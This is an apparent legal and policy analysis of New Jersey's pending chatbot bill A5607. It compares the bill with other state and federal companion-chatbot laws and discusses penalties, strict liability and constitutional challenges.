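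The Act separately bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, again only where the harm is significant. The list does not include loneliness, though a lawyer could try to argue that it is part of a person's social situation.

American states can also use their general consumer protection laws to defend adults. In October, eight states sued OpenAI under these laws, alleging that ChatGPT hurt children and deceived adults.

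### Companion laws in California and New York

California's SB 243 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers any AI system that gives humanlike responses, can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) notes that this definition may cover tutors and general assistants, even if companionship is not their main purpose. Oregon's definition is much narrower and requires the same combination of features as New Jersey's A4732, including unprompted emotional questions.

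All three West Coast laws exempt chatbots used only for customer service, although Washington's exemption doesn't cover a chatbot that sustains a relationship and is likely to elicit emotional responses. The furniture store in Red Bank would therefore have no duties under these laws if its chatbot only discussed sofas and deliveries, but under A5607 it would have nearly all the duties of a companion app operator.

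California's SB 243 mainly requires disclosures and a plan for users in crisis. A company may not let its AI companion talk to anyone unless it has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a hotline or similar service. The law doesn't name any manipulative engagement tactics, so Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) warns companies that complying with it won't be enough in Washington and Oregon.

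Washington's protocols must also cover eating disorders, and companies there must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from describing how to commit self-harm. Oregon requires companies to use clinical expertise to decide how to respond if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving a referral. DistressBench found that current models often recognize a crisis but miss a step in directing the person to help, a weakness that Oregon's rule addresses.

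New York's older companion law, which protects adults as well as minors, took effect on November 5, 2025. According to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), it requires operators to detect and address suicidal thoughts, refer those users to crisis services, and regularly tell users that they are not talking to a human.

A5607's official statement does not mention a crisis protocol, but the Attorney General could require one in the rules on reducing risks.

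The reports these laws require mostly cover crisis referrals. From July 2027, California operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many referrals they issued and what protocols they use. Oregon companies must post a similar report by December 31 each year, and Washington companies must publish the number of referrals they issued the previous year.

A referral count is a poor measure of risk. Like OpenAI's counts of struggling users, it can rise without the chatbot doing more harm, for instance if the app gets better at detecting distress. It also doesn't measure manipulation, since an app that begs every user to stay could still report no referrals.

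California has since added a requirement closer to a risk assessment. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a set of child-safety bills on September 10, 2026, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). ABC News reports that legislation he signed that month requires chatbot developers to assess the dangers their models pose to children and explain what they did to remove them. An independent auditor must then check whether the developers are complying. ABC News does not say how often developers must do the assessment, but SB 1119, a California bill with a similar duty, proposed a yearly one.

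### New Jersey's own companion bill

A separate New Jersey bill, A5272, would establish "safety requirements for artificial intelligence companion operators", according to FastDemocracy's *A 5272* (2026). Its Senate counterpart is S4474. The Assembly bill was introduced on June 15 and sent to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, and it was still there in July.

A5272 would overlap considerably with A5607 because every companion app is a chatbot, and the owner of the Trenton app would probably have to obey both laws. A5272's title does not specify its safety requirements, but if they resemble those in other states' companion laws, they would include a crisis protocol and perhaps notices. In that case, A5272 would mostly add requirements that A5607 lacks. The two would be more likely to conflict if A5272 also required a risk review, because a company could then face two definitions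 of harm and two deadlines.

The Legislature could avoid that by letting one assessment satisfy both laws. It would also have to decide how A5272 fits with A4732, the bill on reminders that a companion isn't human.

### Bills from the same template

Illinois's HB5044 uses only the liability section of the People-First model. Representative Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz introduced it on February 10, 2026, and Illinois was not among the 11 states with chatbot laws in June. Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (2026) keeps the model's broad definitions of a chatbot and a provider, treats chatbots as products, and makes a provider liable for injuries to users even if it took all reasonable care. An injured user could seek actual damages, a court order and attorney's fees.

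The Illinois bill omits the limits on data, the notices and the risk assessment. It would therefore give companies a reason to worry about the consequences of manipulation, but no instructions about manipulation itself. To sue under such a law, the man in Trenton would have to show that the app injured him, not just that it profiled him or sent messages urging him to stay.

Representative Foushee's federal bill keeps much more of the model. The House text, dated July 9, had no bill number yet. It combines the monthly assessment from the model's January version with the specific harms from the June version, including emotional dependence and compulsive usage. Companies would publish information about the assessment at least quarterly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, would have a year to write the rules. A5607's official statement includes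 no such deadline.

The federal bill also departs from the model in ways that matter for manipulation:

- Its definition of a chatbot excludes software that gives only "contextualized replies" and can't discuss topics outside a narrow purpose. A furniture store's chatbot might escape most of the bill, provided it couldn't be drawn into other subjects.
- It drops the limit on creating a profile and keeps only the limit on using one. A company could label someone "lonely" without a request, as long as it didn't misuse the label.
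- Its definition of profiling includes inferring "emotional vulnerability", but the limit on use mentions only personality and behavioral characteristics. The company could argue that "lonely" is neither.
- It adds a right to have a chat log deleted on request, and a right to be transferred from a customer-service chatbot to a human in the United States.

Like the June revision, the federal bill would require companies to disable risky features for minors but not for adults. People injured by a violation could sue for much more than the $1,000 per violation available in California and Oregon. If a company left such a feature on for a minor, they could recover at least $50,000 on top of actual damages. That minimum would rise to $100,000 if emotional dependence or compulsive use resulted, and to $250,000 for a death, a suicide attempt or a psychiatric emergency. The bill also keeps companies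 liable for injuries without proof of carelessness, although it does not describe a chatbot as a product.

### How unusual is a monthly assessment?

The table compares A5607, as its official statement and Giella describe it, with these laws and bills.

| Law or bill | Who is covered | Does it name tactics? | How often must companies review or report? | Who may sue or penalize? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
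| New Jersey A5607 (pending) | Users of almost any chatbot | No | Risk assessment every month | Injured users; the state, for penalties |
| Washington HB 2225 | Users of companion chatbots | Yes, for minors | Publishes the previous year's crisis referrals | The state and injured users, under its consumer protection act |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Users of companions, narrowly defined | Yes, for minors | Public report every year | Injured users |
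| California SB 243 | Users of companion chatbots | No | Report to the state every year, from July 2027 | Injured users |
| New York's 2025 law | Users of companion chatbots | No | No regular report | The attorney general |
| New York's 2026 law | Users of companions who are under 18 | Yes | None reported by ABC News | The attorney general |
| EU AI Act's manipulation ban | Everyone | Only in general terms | None under the ban itself | Regulators |
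| Illinois HB5044 (as introduced) | Users of almost any chatbot | No | Never | Injured users |
| People-First Chatbot Act (July text) | Users of most chatbots | No, but it bars risky features for minors | Risk assessment every month, publication every quarter | The FTC, states and injured people |

A monthly assessment would be unusual. None of the enacted laws in the table requires one, and the only other monthly schedule is in a bill based on the same template. Each yearly report in California and Oregon also takes much less work, since a company can count referrals from its records without testing anything.

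The monthly interval is unusual but may be justified, because a yearly report can describe a chatbot that the company replaced ten months earlier. However, New Jersey would have no other state's experience to help it decide how thorough monthly assessments could realistically be. California's independent audit may be a better safeguard than more frequent assessments.

### What would A5607 catch that the other laws miss?

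A5607's main advantage is that it would protect adults. The Washington, Oregon and New York bans on manipulative tactics cover only users under 18, whereas A5607's limits on profiling would apply to the man in Trenton and to a retiree using a general-purpose assistant.

The limits on data can also cover manipulation that isn't visible in the conversation. For example, an app might use a user's profile to decide when to offer a subscription, and a moderator who read the offer might see nothing wrong with it.

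The other laws mostly protect children better than A5607 would. Washington's list covers romance, secrecy and pleas to stay, all of which a chatbot can produce without a profile of the user. A5607 might require a parent's consent before a child could use the chatbot, but the official statement contains no rule against these tactics once the parent has agreed. The Attorney General or a companion bill would have to add one.

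A legislature can combine the two approaches. Gluck and Fryc's tracker marks Michigan's SB 760, which has passed one chamber, as restricting both engagement optimization and the use of data for training. New Jersey could add Washington's list to A5607. It could also extend parts of the list to adults, although a ban on imitating romance would be much harder to justify for adults who chose a romantic companion.

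### Who writes these laws?

NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that the technology industry has had heavy input into many state chatbot bills, and that some of the resulting laws exempt most of the most popular chatbots. Consumer advocates consider even California's SB 243, the model for several other states' bills, friendly to industry.

In March, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. All six resembled Oregon's law, but all but Georgia's exempted chatbots housed within another service. That exemption could cover companies such as Meta and Google, which put chatbots inside products people already use. The bills also restricted lawsuits, in some cases leaving enforcement entirely to the attorney general, and narrowed when a company must treat a user as a child. Arizona's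 extra protections, for example, applied only to "an account holder who is a minor", which excluded children using a chatbot without an account.

Google supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and one of its representatives suggested changes to Hawaii's bill at a hearing. The bills' similar wording suggests some coordination but doesn't show who wrote each exemption. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, told Transformer that he had not seen a model bill and that Google worked with lawmakers on individual provisions.

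Bagchi also defended the industry's position on children's ages, arguing that "there's no way to verify a user is a minor without being privacy invasive". He has a point, which also applies to A5607. If New Jersey kept the model's rule for users whom a provider "should know" are children, cautious companies might collect more information about everyone's age.

By June, four of the six states had passed chatbot laws. Nebraska passed a different bill from the one Transformer had examined, and Orrick says Idaho's law closely follows Nebraska's.

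Advocacy groups also use templates, and A5607 is based on one, the January model. Transformer found that five of the six bills exempt a chatbot inside another service. The January model has no such exemption, so A5607 has a much broader scope and would apparently cover an assistant built into a search engine or a messaging app, as long as it simulated conversation. If the Appropriations Committee added the exemption, a stand-alone companion app would still have to assess its risks every month, but a similar character inside a social network might not.

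## Who would enforce the duties, and what would a violation cost?

A5607 would expose chatbot providers to three kinds of legal action. The state could collect $5,000 for each violation and ask a court to order the provider to comply. Users could sue over some violations and recover at least $5,000 for each. Users injured by a chatbot could bring product liability claims, and the provider might have to pay even if it had been careful. Probably only the Attorney General could enforce the monthly assessment, because the model bill doesn't let users sue over it.

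### Penalties and court orders

The official statement that Pizarro reproduces sets the civil penalty "in the amount of $5,000 for each violation". That wording suggests a fixed sum, so the total would depend on how many violations the court counted. Other bills set a maximum and let a judge decide the amount. For example, LegiPlex's *New Jersey Assembly Bill A2710* (2026) describes a pending ban on simulated relationships with AI, with penalties of up to $25,000.

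The official statement doesn't mention a defense for companies that tried to comply. Giella contrasts A5607 with A5090, another pending New Jersey bill, which would penalize generative AI platforms $20,000 for each failure to prevent certain harmful conduct. A5090 has a much higher penalty, but it would excuse companies that had made reasonable efforts.

The Attorney General could also seek a court order against a provider, which could matter more to a large company than the penalty. For example, a court could order the company behind a companion app to stop using profiles to time its subscription offers, and the company could be held in contempt if it disobeyed.

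The model bill would also let district attorneys and municipalities sue. New Jersey's official statement mentions only the Attorney General, so a city such as Newark might not be able to bring its own case. The Attorney General's office would have trouble spotting a missed assessment, since the official statement doesn't mention any requirement that companies send them to the state. The clearest public sign of a missed assessment would be missing or outdated information on a company's website.

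### Which violations could users sue over?

According to the official statement, the bill would let users sue in Superior Court, New Jersey's main trial court, over "certain provisions" that the statement doesn't name. Both versions of the model legislation by Winters and colleagues allow suits over the privacy and transparency sections but not the assessment section. The privacy section covers limits on advertising, profiling, training and sale, as well as data security and users' right to download their chats.

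A5607 probably makes the same distinction, because it follows the January model closely and "certain provisions" implies that some are excluded. If so, a user could not sue just because a company had skipped its assessments or ignored the Attorney General's rules on reducing risks. Both duties could then go unenforced if the Attorney General had other priorities.

A user who won would receive actual damages or $5,000 for each violation, whichever was greater, plus reasonable attorney's fees and court costs. (Giella mentions only actual damages, but the official statement includes the $5,000 minimum.) The minimum matters because privacy violations often cause no measurable loss. If a provider sold a woman's chats about her debts to a lender, she might not be able to prove that it cost her anything. The prospect of at least $5,000 plus legal fees would make it much easier for her to find a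 lawyer.

She might still have to show some kind of harm. Under the model legislation, a violation of its privacy or transparency rules is itself an injury, but New Jersey's official statement refers to a user "who has been harmed by a violation". In *Spade v. Select Comfort* (2018), the New Jersey Supreme Court considered a similar question about a consumer law that lets "aggrieved" customers sue. It held that a violation alone was not enough, but that the harm didn't have to be financial. If courts read A5607 the same way, the woman could probably sue over the distress of learning about the sale. A man who never noticed that a company had trained a model on his chats would have a weaker case.

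The New Jersey bill may also differ from the model on the size of awards. The model adds punitive damages for reckless and knowing violations, and it caps a user's minimum award at $5,000 in total for all violations of the transparency section. The official statement mentions neither provision.

The cap could greatly reduce what a user recovers if A5607 requires hourly notices that a chatbot isn't human. Suppose the companion app failed to show the man in Trenton four required notices each night for 30 nights. At $5,000 for each missed notice, he could claim $600,000. Under the model's cap he would get $5,000, unless he could prove greater actual damages.

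### What counts as one violation?

Neither the official statement nor the model bill defines a violation. A2710, by contrast, would treat each instance of prohibited conduct as a separate violation, according to LegiPlex. The table shows how much the state could collect from a provider with 10,000 users, depending on how a court counted violations.

| What the provider did | What counts as one violation | Civil penalty |
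|---|---|---|
| Missed 12 monthly assessments | Each month | $60,000 |
| Missed 12 monthly assessments | Each user, each month | $600 million |
| Used every user's chat log for advertising | The whole practice | $5,000 |
| Used every user's chat log for advertising | Each user | $50 million |
| Used every user's chat log to choose 20 ads | Each ad | $1 billion |

Counting violations by month makes the most sense for the assessments, because the provider owes one a month however many users it has. The model's rule on advertising protects "a user's chat log", which supports counting by user. The billion-dollar figure is less likely, but nothing in the official statement rules it out.

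If courts counted this way, the penalty for skipping assessments would be too small to deter a large developer. Running the tests might cost more than paying $60,000 a year, so the state would have to rely on court orders. Ignoring the duty to reduce risks could cost much more. If the Attorney General's rules prohibited messages that plead with users to stay, and an app sent them to 10,000 people, the penalty could be $5,000 if a court counted one violation, or $50 million if it counted one for each person.

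Users could also sue over the advertising. If all 10,000 won the minimum, the company would owe them another $50 million plus their legal fees. The official statement doesn't say that one payment would reduce the other. Few people would sue individually, but a class action could combine their claims. New Jersey's court rules generally allow class actions, though the official statement doesn't mention them.

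Gadget Review's *New Jersey Wants to Make AI Companies Pay $5,000 for Every Violation* (2026) cites a warning, reported by the ABA Journal, that the bill's damages create "outsized litigation exposure". This is a reasonable concern about the data rules, especially for small businesses. If the furniture store in Red Bank forgot to delete the chat logs of 400 customers after two years, it could owe the state $2 million, far more than it would owe for missing a year of assessments. The Legislature could reduce this risk by defining what counts as a violation and giving small businesses, say, 30 days to correct a first mistake.

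### Injury claims and strict liability

The third kind of case would be based on a provider's duty to ensure that its chatbot did not injure users, whether or not the provider had broken one of the bill's data rules. Giella reports that the provider could be liable even if it had taken all reasonable care, or had not supplied the chatbot directly to the injured person.

Suppose the man in Trenton stays up until 2 a.m. most nights because his companion app keeps pleading with him, and one morning he falls asleep at the wheel and breaks his leg. The company has assessed the app every month, followed the Attorney General's rules and found no sign of danger. In an ordinary negligence case, he would have to prove that the company had been careless, and the company could win by showing its record of testing. Under strict liability, he would not have to prove carelessness, so the testing would not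 be a defense.

He would still have to prove that the app caused his injury. The company could argue that he had slept badly since his divorce and would have been awake anyway. UIC Law Library notes that causation is especially hard to prove with AI, because even developers often can't explain a system's decisions. But he might not have to explain why the model generated its messages. His chat logs might show that he tried to say good night at 11, that the character begged him to stay, and that he was still typing three hours later.

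New Jersey generally gives people two years to sue over an injury, and A5607 would normally make companies delete chat logs after two years. If the man waited until the deadline, the company might already have deleted the conversations from before the crash. He could protect himself by downloading them early or by having a lawyer tell the company to preserve them.

### How would this fit with New Jersey's Product Liability Act?

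New Jersey's Product Liability Act, passed in 1987, doesn't define "product", so a chatbot company can argue that it provides a service and that the Act doesn't apply. This distinction has helped defendants in other states get cases dismissed, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers. A5607 would end that argument in New Jersey by declaring chatbots to be products.

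It is less clear whether an injured user would have to prove that the chatbot was defective. The Act requires proof that a product departed from its maker's design, lacked adequate warnings or had a defective design. The model bill doesn't mention defects and makes a provider liable for "any injury it caused a user through the use of its chatbot". A New Jersey court could treat this as a new kind of claim or still require one of the Act's three defects.

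If the man in Trenton had to prove a defective design, the company could usually defend itself by showing that there was no practical and feasible alternative. That would be difficult here, because in the audit by De Freitas and colleagues, the wellness app Flourish never pleaded with users.

A careful assessment could help a company under the existing Act if its tests showed that a proposed alternative was impractical or created other dangers. The adequacy of a warning under the Act depends on what a reasonably prudent company would have provided, so evidence of care would be relevant there too.

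The furniture store would have its own reason to prefer the existing Act. Under it, a business that only sells or passes along a product can usually avoid strict liability by identifying the manufacturer, unless it had significant control over the design or knew about the defect. A5607 might remove that protection by making every provider liable, but the model bill preserves any "defense available at law", which would give the store an argument that the protection still applies.

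The federal AI LEAD Act, introduced in 2025 by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would be more lenient toward businesses that deploy someone else's AI system. It would also classify AI systems as products, but according to UIC Law Library, it would hold these businesses liable only if they substantially modified or intentionally misused the system.

Classifying chatbots as products could also have drawbacks for users. New Jersey courts generally treat the Product Liability Act as replacing negligence claims over injuries from products, so users could lose a claim they may have today. The model legislation is meant to avoid this by preserving users' existing claims, but it's unclear from the official statement whether A5607 does the same. The Act also doesn't cover purely financial losses. A retiree who lost his savings by following a chatbot's investment tip would have to rely on the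 bill's separate duty to prevent injury, if "injury" includes losing money, or on another law, such as one against fraud.

### Would companies test their chatbots honestly?

A person who sues a company can normally demand its relevant internal records, and a lawyer would probably request the monthly assessments first. Suppose the companion app's February report recorded that its character pleaded with users in 20 percent of goodbyes and that some users were losing sleep. If the man in Trenton crashed his car in May, that report could help him prove that the design was defective and had caused his injury. If the company had done nothing about the problem, he might also seek punitive damages.

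The company probably couldn't keep the report secret by arguing that it was a review of the company's own conduct. In *Payton v. New Jersey Turnpike Authority* (1997), the New Jersey Supreme Court refused to create a general privilege for such reviews. Courts instead weigh the need for confidentiality against the other side's need for the evidence. A company could have its lawyers direct some of the testing and claim privilege for their communications, but giving the underlying facts to a lawyer would not make them secret.

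This gives companies a reason to avoid looking for problems, though strict liability partly counteracts it. In a negligence case, a company that never tested for a danger may be able to argue that it could not have known about it. Under strict liability, that argument would help much less, because the company could have to pay anyway. Finding a problem early would at least give it a chance to prevent injuries.

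The effect would depend on the cost of fixing the problem. Suppose a company expects 10 successful injury claims at $300,000 each, or $3 million in total. If removing the character's pleas would cost $1 million and prevent eight of those claims, the company's total cost would fall to $1.6 million, so it would have a good reason to test for the problem and fix it. But if removing the pleas would cost $4 million in lost subscriptions, it would be cheaper to keep them and pay the claims, and the company would not want a report showing that it had known about the danger.

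Strict liability would therefore encourage honest testing for problems that are cheap to fix, but discourage it for highly profitable features. A chatbot's pleas that keep people online could easily be one of those features. Metrics set by the Attorney General would help by forcing every company to look for the same problems. The Legislature could also bar plaintiffs from using an assessment's findings as evidence if the company fixed the problem within, say, 60 days. Injured users would lose some useful evidence, but companies would have less reason to avoid writing down what they found.

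### Are chatbots really products?

NetChoice (2026) opposed the Illinois bill, which uses the model's liability section, mainly because the bill would treat chatbots as products. NetChoice argues that strict liability suits a brake pad, which stays the same after manufacture and fails predictably. It says a chatbot's answers depend on what users type, and the same answer can help one person and harm another depending on how they interpret it. NetChoice would rather have courts ask whether the provider was negligent or committed fraud, both of which it says existing law already covers.

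Winters and colleagues made the opposing case in January, before NetChoice testified. They write that chatbots are "products, not people", and that the companies that make and release them should answer for the harm the chatbots cause, "just like a charger that starts a fire" or an airbag that fails in a crash. EPIC's Kara Williams told Illinois lawmakers in May that the bill offered "justice for people who have suffered severe harm because of these dangerous products".

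The charger comparison shows who should be responsible, but it doesn't address NetChoice's point that chatbots are less predictable. A better answer is that product law already deals with products whose effects vary. NetChoice itself lists pharmaceuticals among the products that suit strict liability, yet a drug that helps most patients can seriously harm someone with an allergy. A court can also handle updates by judging the version the injured person was using, provided the company kept a record of it.

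NetChoice's criticism of the wording is stronger. It says the Illinois bill doesn't explain what it means for a provider to cause an injury through a chatbot's use, and that a company might have to pay even if the user had misused the system or ignored its warnings. NetChoice goes too far when it suggests that a provider could be liable for harm unrelated to the chatbot's design, because the user would still have to prove causation. But the text doesn't require a defect, and a chatbot can contribute to an injury without one. For example, a man might follow a chatbot's sound bread recipe and burn his hand on the oven.

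New Jersey could deal with that objection by requiring proof of a defect, as its Product Liability Act does. A companion app that pleads with users not to leave could still qualify as defective, while a chatbot that gave someone a sound recipe would not.

Ross Barnes, the AI consultant, told Giella that customers who get bad advice mainly want to know who is responsible for it, even if it came from a model. He expects other states to follow if one adopts this approach, and companies to build to the strictest standard "rather than run fifty versions". NetChoice predicts that some companies will stop developing AI applications. A large developer seems more likely to build to the strictest standard, but a small business like the furniture store might decide that a chatbot isn't worth the risk.

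## Could New Jersey enforce these rules under the Constitution and federal law?

New Jersey could probably enforce most of A5607, though a lawsuit might delay parts of it for years. The parts most vulnerable to a legal challenge are any rules controlling what a chatbot tells adults and any requirement that a company publish its opinion of its own product's harms. Limits on selling and storing chats are much safer. These are predictions, because most of the relevant rulings concern social media rather than chatbots.

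If the bill passes, a court challenge is likely. NetChoice regularly sues over state internet laws, and in November 2026 it was suing New York and Vermont over theirs on children's internet use (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids' online laws*). Many of the closest rulings come from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. New Jersey is in the Third Circuit, so its federal courts could follow those rulings but would not have to.

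### Is a chatbot's output speech?

If the First Amendment protects what chatbots write, New Jersey would find it harder to restrict their answers or hold companies liable for them. The best-known test is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Megan Garcia filed after her teenage son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024. According to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025), she alleged that the company's chatbots presented themselves as "a real person, a licensed psychotherapist, and an adult lover".

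The company argued that the First Amendment barred the suit, as it had barred suits over music, films and video games. Its lawyer cited Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" as an example, the Daily Journal reports. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the case continue, writing that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech. She was deciding only whether to dismiss the case at an early stage, so she left the question open.

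Conway also allowed product liability claims over the app's design, but not over the ideas it expressed. Courts might have trouble separating the two under A5607. If a companion app pleads with users to stay, an injured user would call the plea a design feature, and the company would call it speech.

No appeals court reviewed Conway's decision, because Character.AI and Google agreed in January to settle this and similar cases (Fortune, 2026). The free-speech group FIRE calls Conway's analysis "cursory" (*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*). OpenAI has since raised a free-speech defense in a suit by a widow who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University. She is asking a federal court to reject that defense (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

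Some argue that the First Amendment doesn't protect chatbot output because a model has no intentions and nobody at the company chooses its words. The Tech Justice Law Project, which worked on Garcia's side, notes that Conway relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's doubts about protecting algorithmic output when no human intervenes. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that output is speech and that treating it otherwise would let the government decide which answers an AI may give. Users also have a right to receive information, whatever rights the chatbot or its maker has.

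Barthold's position seems stronger for most output. A state surely could not ban chatbots from criticizing its governor. But courts could protect most answers and still let states act against fraud or encouragement of suicide, as they can with human speech. Full protection would weaken A5607's liability section the most. The think tank AEI expects it to defeat most injury claims unless the output met the demanding legal test for incitement.

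### Limits on data

The data limits don't depend on whether chatbot output is speech, but companies could argue that using data is protected speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of pharmacy records to market drugs to doctors. The Court objected that the law singled out marketing while letting others use the same records, and it suggested that a broader privacy law would be a different case.

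A5607's ban on selling chat logs looks fairly safe because it would apply to every buyer. The advertising rule is closer to Vermont's law because it singles out one use of the data, and it lacks the exception Vermont made for doctors who consented. New Jersey could make the rule easier to defend by letting adults consent, although many would probably click "yes" without thinking.

The bill's limits on profiling resemble a California law that restricts personalized social media feeds for minors. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit refused to block some of that law's main provisions. Crowell & Moring's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025) presents the ruling as an example of how state laws can survive First Amendment challenges. It also notes that a trade group can have difficulty suing on behalf of its members, because whether an algorithm expresses anything may depend on how each company's algorithm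 works.

Vague wording could be a bigger problem. On March 12, 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled again on California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, a children's privacy and safety law. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, it kept the law's limits on data use and dark patterns blocked because they "do not clearly delineate the proscribed conduct". One limit barred companies from using a child's data in ways "materially detrimental" to the child's well-being. EPIC emphasizes that the court objected to certain terms and did not find that these limits burdened speech, so California could rewrite them.

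A5607's data rules are more concrete. To decide whether a use of data is "necessary to fulfill an express request", a company can start with what the user typed. The phrase "personality or behavioral characteristics" is less clear, since it may or may not include loneliness. The model legislation also uses the term "dark pattern", but only to specify when consent is invalid.

The rule on children's data carries more risk. If New Jersey required a parent's consent for everyone under 18, a 17-year-old could lose access to much lawful information. Courts have disagreed about similar rules for social media. The Sixth Circuit upheld Ohio's restrictions on minors in June 2026, a ruling that Mike Masnick attributes to "moral panic" (Masnick and Gellis, *netchoice*). Ohio's law covers children under 16, so setting New Jersey's age at 13 would be safer than 18.

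### Required notices

If A5607 includes the model's notice that a chatbot isn't human, companies could argue that the state is forcing them to speak. Courts are usually lenient about short, factual and uncontroversial disclosures in commerce, but stricter when the government makes a company deliver a disputed message.

States have faced legal challenges over health warnings on social media. In November 2025 a federal judge blocked Colorado from requiring notices to minors about social media's health effects. The judge applied strict scrutiny, under which a law must have a compelling reason and restrict no more than necessary (Mealey's *Colo. Federal Judge Grants NetChoice Injunctive Relief In Social Media Law Dispute*, 2025). On November 13, 2026, NetChoice sued New York over its warning labels, which *NetChoice Sues New York* describes as "state-scripted" (Foster, 2026). There is a similar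 suit in California (Bilyk, *'No 1st Amend exception for CA'*, 2026).

A notice that "this is a chatbot" is much easier to defend, because it states a fact the company cannot seriously dispute. The model's requirements for the notice's size and frequency are more vulnerable. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court rejected a California notice for unlicensed pregnancy centers partly because it was too burdensome. A billboard with a two-word message might have needed a 29-word notice in as many as 13 languages. The model's notice would be shorter, but it would have to match the largest text on the screen and reappear every hour. New Jersey would need evidence that repeating the notice helps, and the drafters do not cite any.

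The rule on professional claims should be enforceable in ordinary cases, such as when a chatbot falsely calls itself a licensed psychotherapist, because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising. The rule is harder to defend if it also stops a hospital from truthfully telling patients that a nurse approved an answer.

### Published assessments

The monthly assessment faces a more serious objection under the First Amendment. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code also required companies to write reports on how their services might harm children, and the Ninth Circuit blocked that requirement in August 2024. The court wrote that the requirement "deputizes covered businesses into serving as censors for the State", as AEI reports. The court applied the First Amendment even though California argued that the reports were confidential, so keeping A5607's assessments private would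 not remove the problem.

Three weeks later, the same court ruled for the social media company X in its challenge to another California law. That law required companies to report to the state every six months on whether and how their platforms defined six categories of content (Smith, 2024, *X Corp. v. Bonta*). The categories included hate speech and misinformation, so the reports would have revealed a company's views on controversial subjects.

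New Jersey's best reply is that its assessment would concern the safety of a company's own product, much like a crash test. That argument would work better for a mostly factual count, such as how often a chatbot pleaded with users to stay in test goodbyes, than for a report on whether its political answers spread harmful ideas, which would require an opinion about lawful speech. "Risks of harm to users" could cover both, so the Attorney General's choice of metrics could decide whether the assessment requirement survived a legal challenge.

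EPIC saw the same weakness in California's reports while the case was pending, and thought the judges were suspicious specifically because the law mentioned harmful content. A New Jersey rule limited to counting events such as failed crisis referrals and chatbots' pleas for users to stay would reduce that risk, though it would miss harms that are harder to count.

### Orders to change a chatbot's behavior

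The duty to reduce risks would become a direct limit on what chatbots can say if the Attorney General prohibited certain replies. In December 2025, a federal judge blocked an Arkansas law that barred social media platforms from using features they know can have harmful effects. Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025) reports that the judge found the law would prohibit "a substantial amount of protected speech". NetChoice was still fighting Arkansas over its social media laws in October 2026, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To Court* (2026).

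A broad New Jersey rule against causing emotional dependence could fail for similar reasons, especially if it protected adults from conversations they wanted. A narrower rule would have a better chance. For example, the state could require an app to stop sending new messages after a user says good night. That rule would not depend on the content of the speech, because it would apply equally to a message that tries to make the user feel guilty and one that gives the weather.

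In March, EPIC (2026) testified to Maryland lawmakers about H.B. 952, a companion chatbot bill. It warned that rules on output that "relates to" self-harm would also cover messages discouraging self-harm. It preferred to target output that encourages suicide or affirms a user's decision to die, because companies are unlikely to claim such messages as their own expression. EPIC considered such rules probably the safest constitutionally, although the law is unsettled.

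EPIC also objected to defining a companion chatbot by whether its output is "likely to elicit emotional responses", because a forecast of sunshine can please one person and disappoint another. It wanted Maryland to replace "social needs" for the same reason. A5607's official statement uses neither phrase, but "risks of harm" could be just as vague until the Attorney General defines it.

### Did the drafters solve these problems?

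No court has tested whether the model can "withstand constitutional challenges", as Winters and colleagues intended it to. Its text avoids some known mistakes, mostly by limiting data use instead of banning opinions or subjects.

A5607's broad definition of a chatbot may both help and hurt it in court. EPIC told Maryland that a narrow definition with many exceptions would hold up less well in court. A broad law is also harder to strike down in full, because a challenger must show that it is unconstitutional in a large share of its applications. In the March ruling, the Ninth Circuit lifted the block on California's age-estimation rule partly because NetChoice had not developed enough evidence for such a broad challenge.

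NetChoice complained that the same definition in the Illinois bill has no clear limit and could cover a Spotify playlist description or a GPS direction. Those examples probably wouldn't qualify, since neither usually simulates conversation, but conversational search engines are a borderline case. New Jersey could reduce the uncertainty by listing a few products that the bill does and doesn't cover.

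The model legislation also has a severability clause, which would keep the rest of the law in force if a court struck down one part. The official statement doesn't mention this clause, but New Jersey law generally favors the same result. A successful challenge to the published assessments would therefore probably leave the ban on selling chats in place.

Johnson (2026), in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, is optimistic about careful drafting. She notes that over the past year the Ninth Circuit has largely rejected NetChoice's attempts to invalidate two major California laws. Johnson advises Common Sense Media, which supported California in one of those cases. Both laws protect children, whereas New Jersey would have to defend many of the same kinds of rules for adults, which is harder.

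### Does Section 230 protect chatbot companies?

Section 230 is a 1996 federal law that prevents courts from treating an internet service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Under this law, people generally can't sue Facebook over a neighbor's defamatory post. A chatbot company could argue that its model only rearranges other people's writing in response to a user's request.

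The argument against Section 230 protection is that the company's own model wrote the answer. Section 230 does not protect a party that is responsible even "in part" for creating the information, and a chatbot usually produces sentences that no user or website supplied. Most of the law's text suggests that chatbot output is not protected, but courts have not settled the question for language models.

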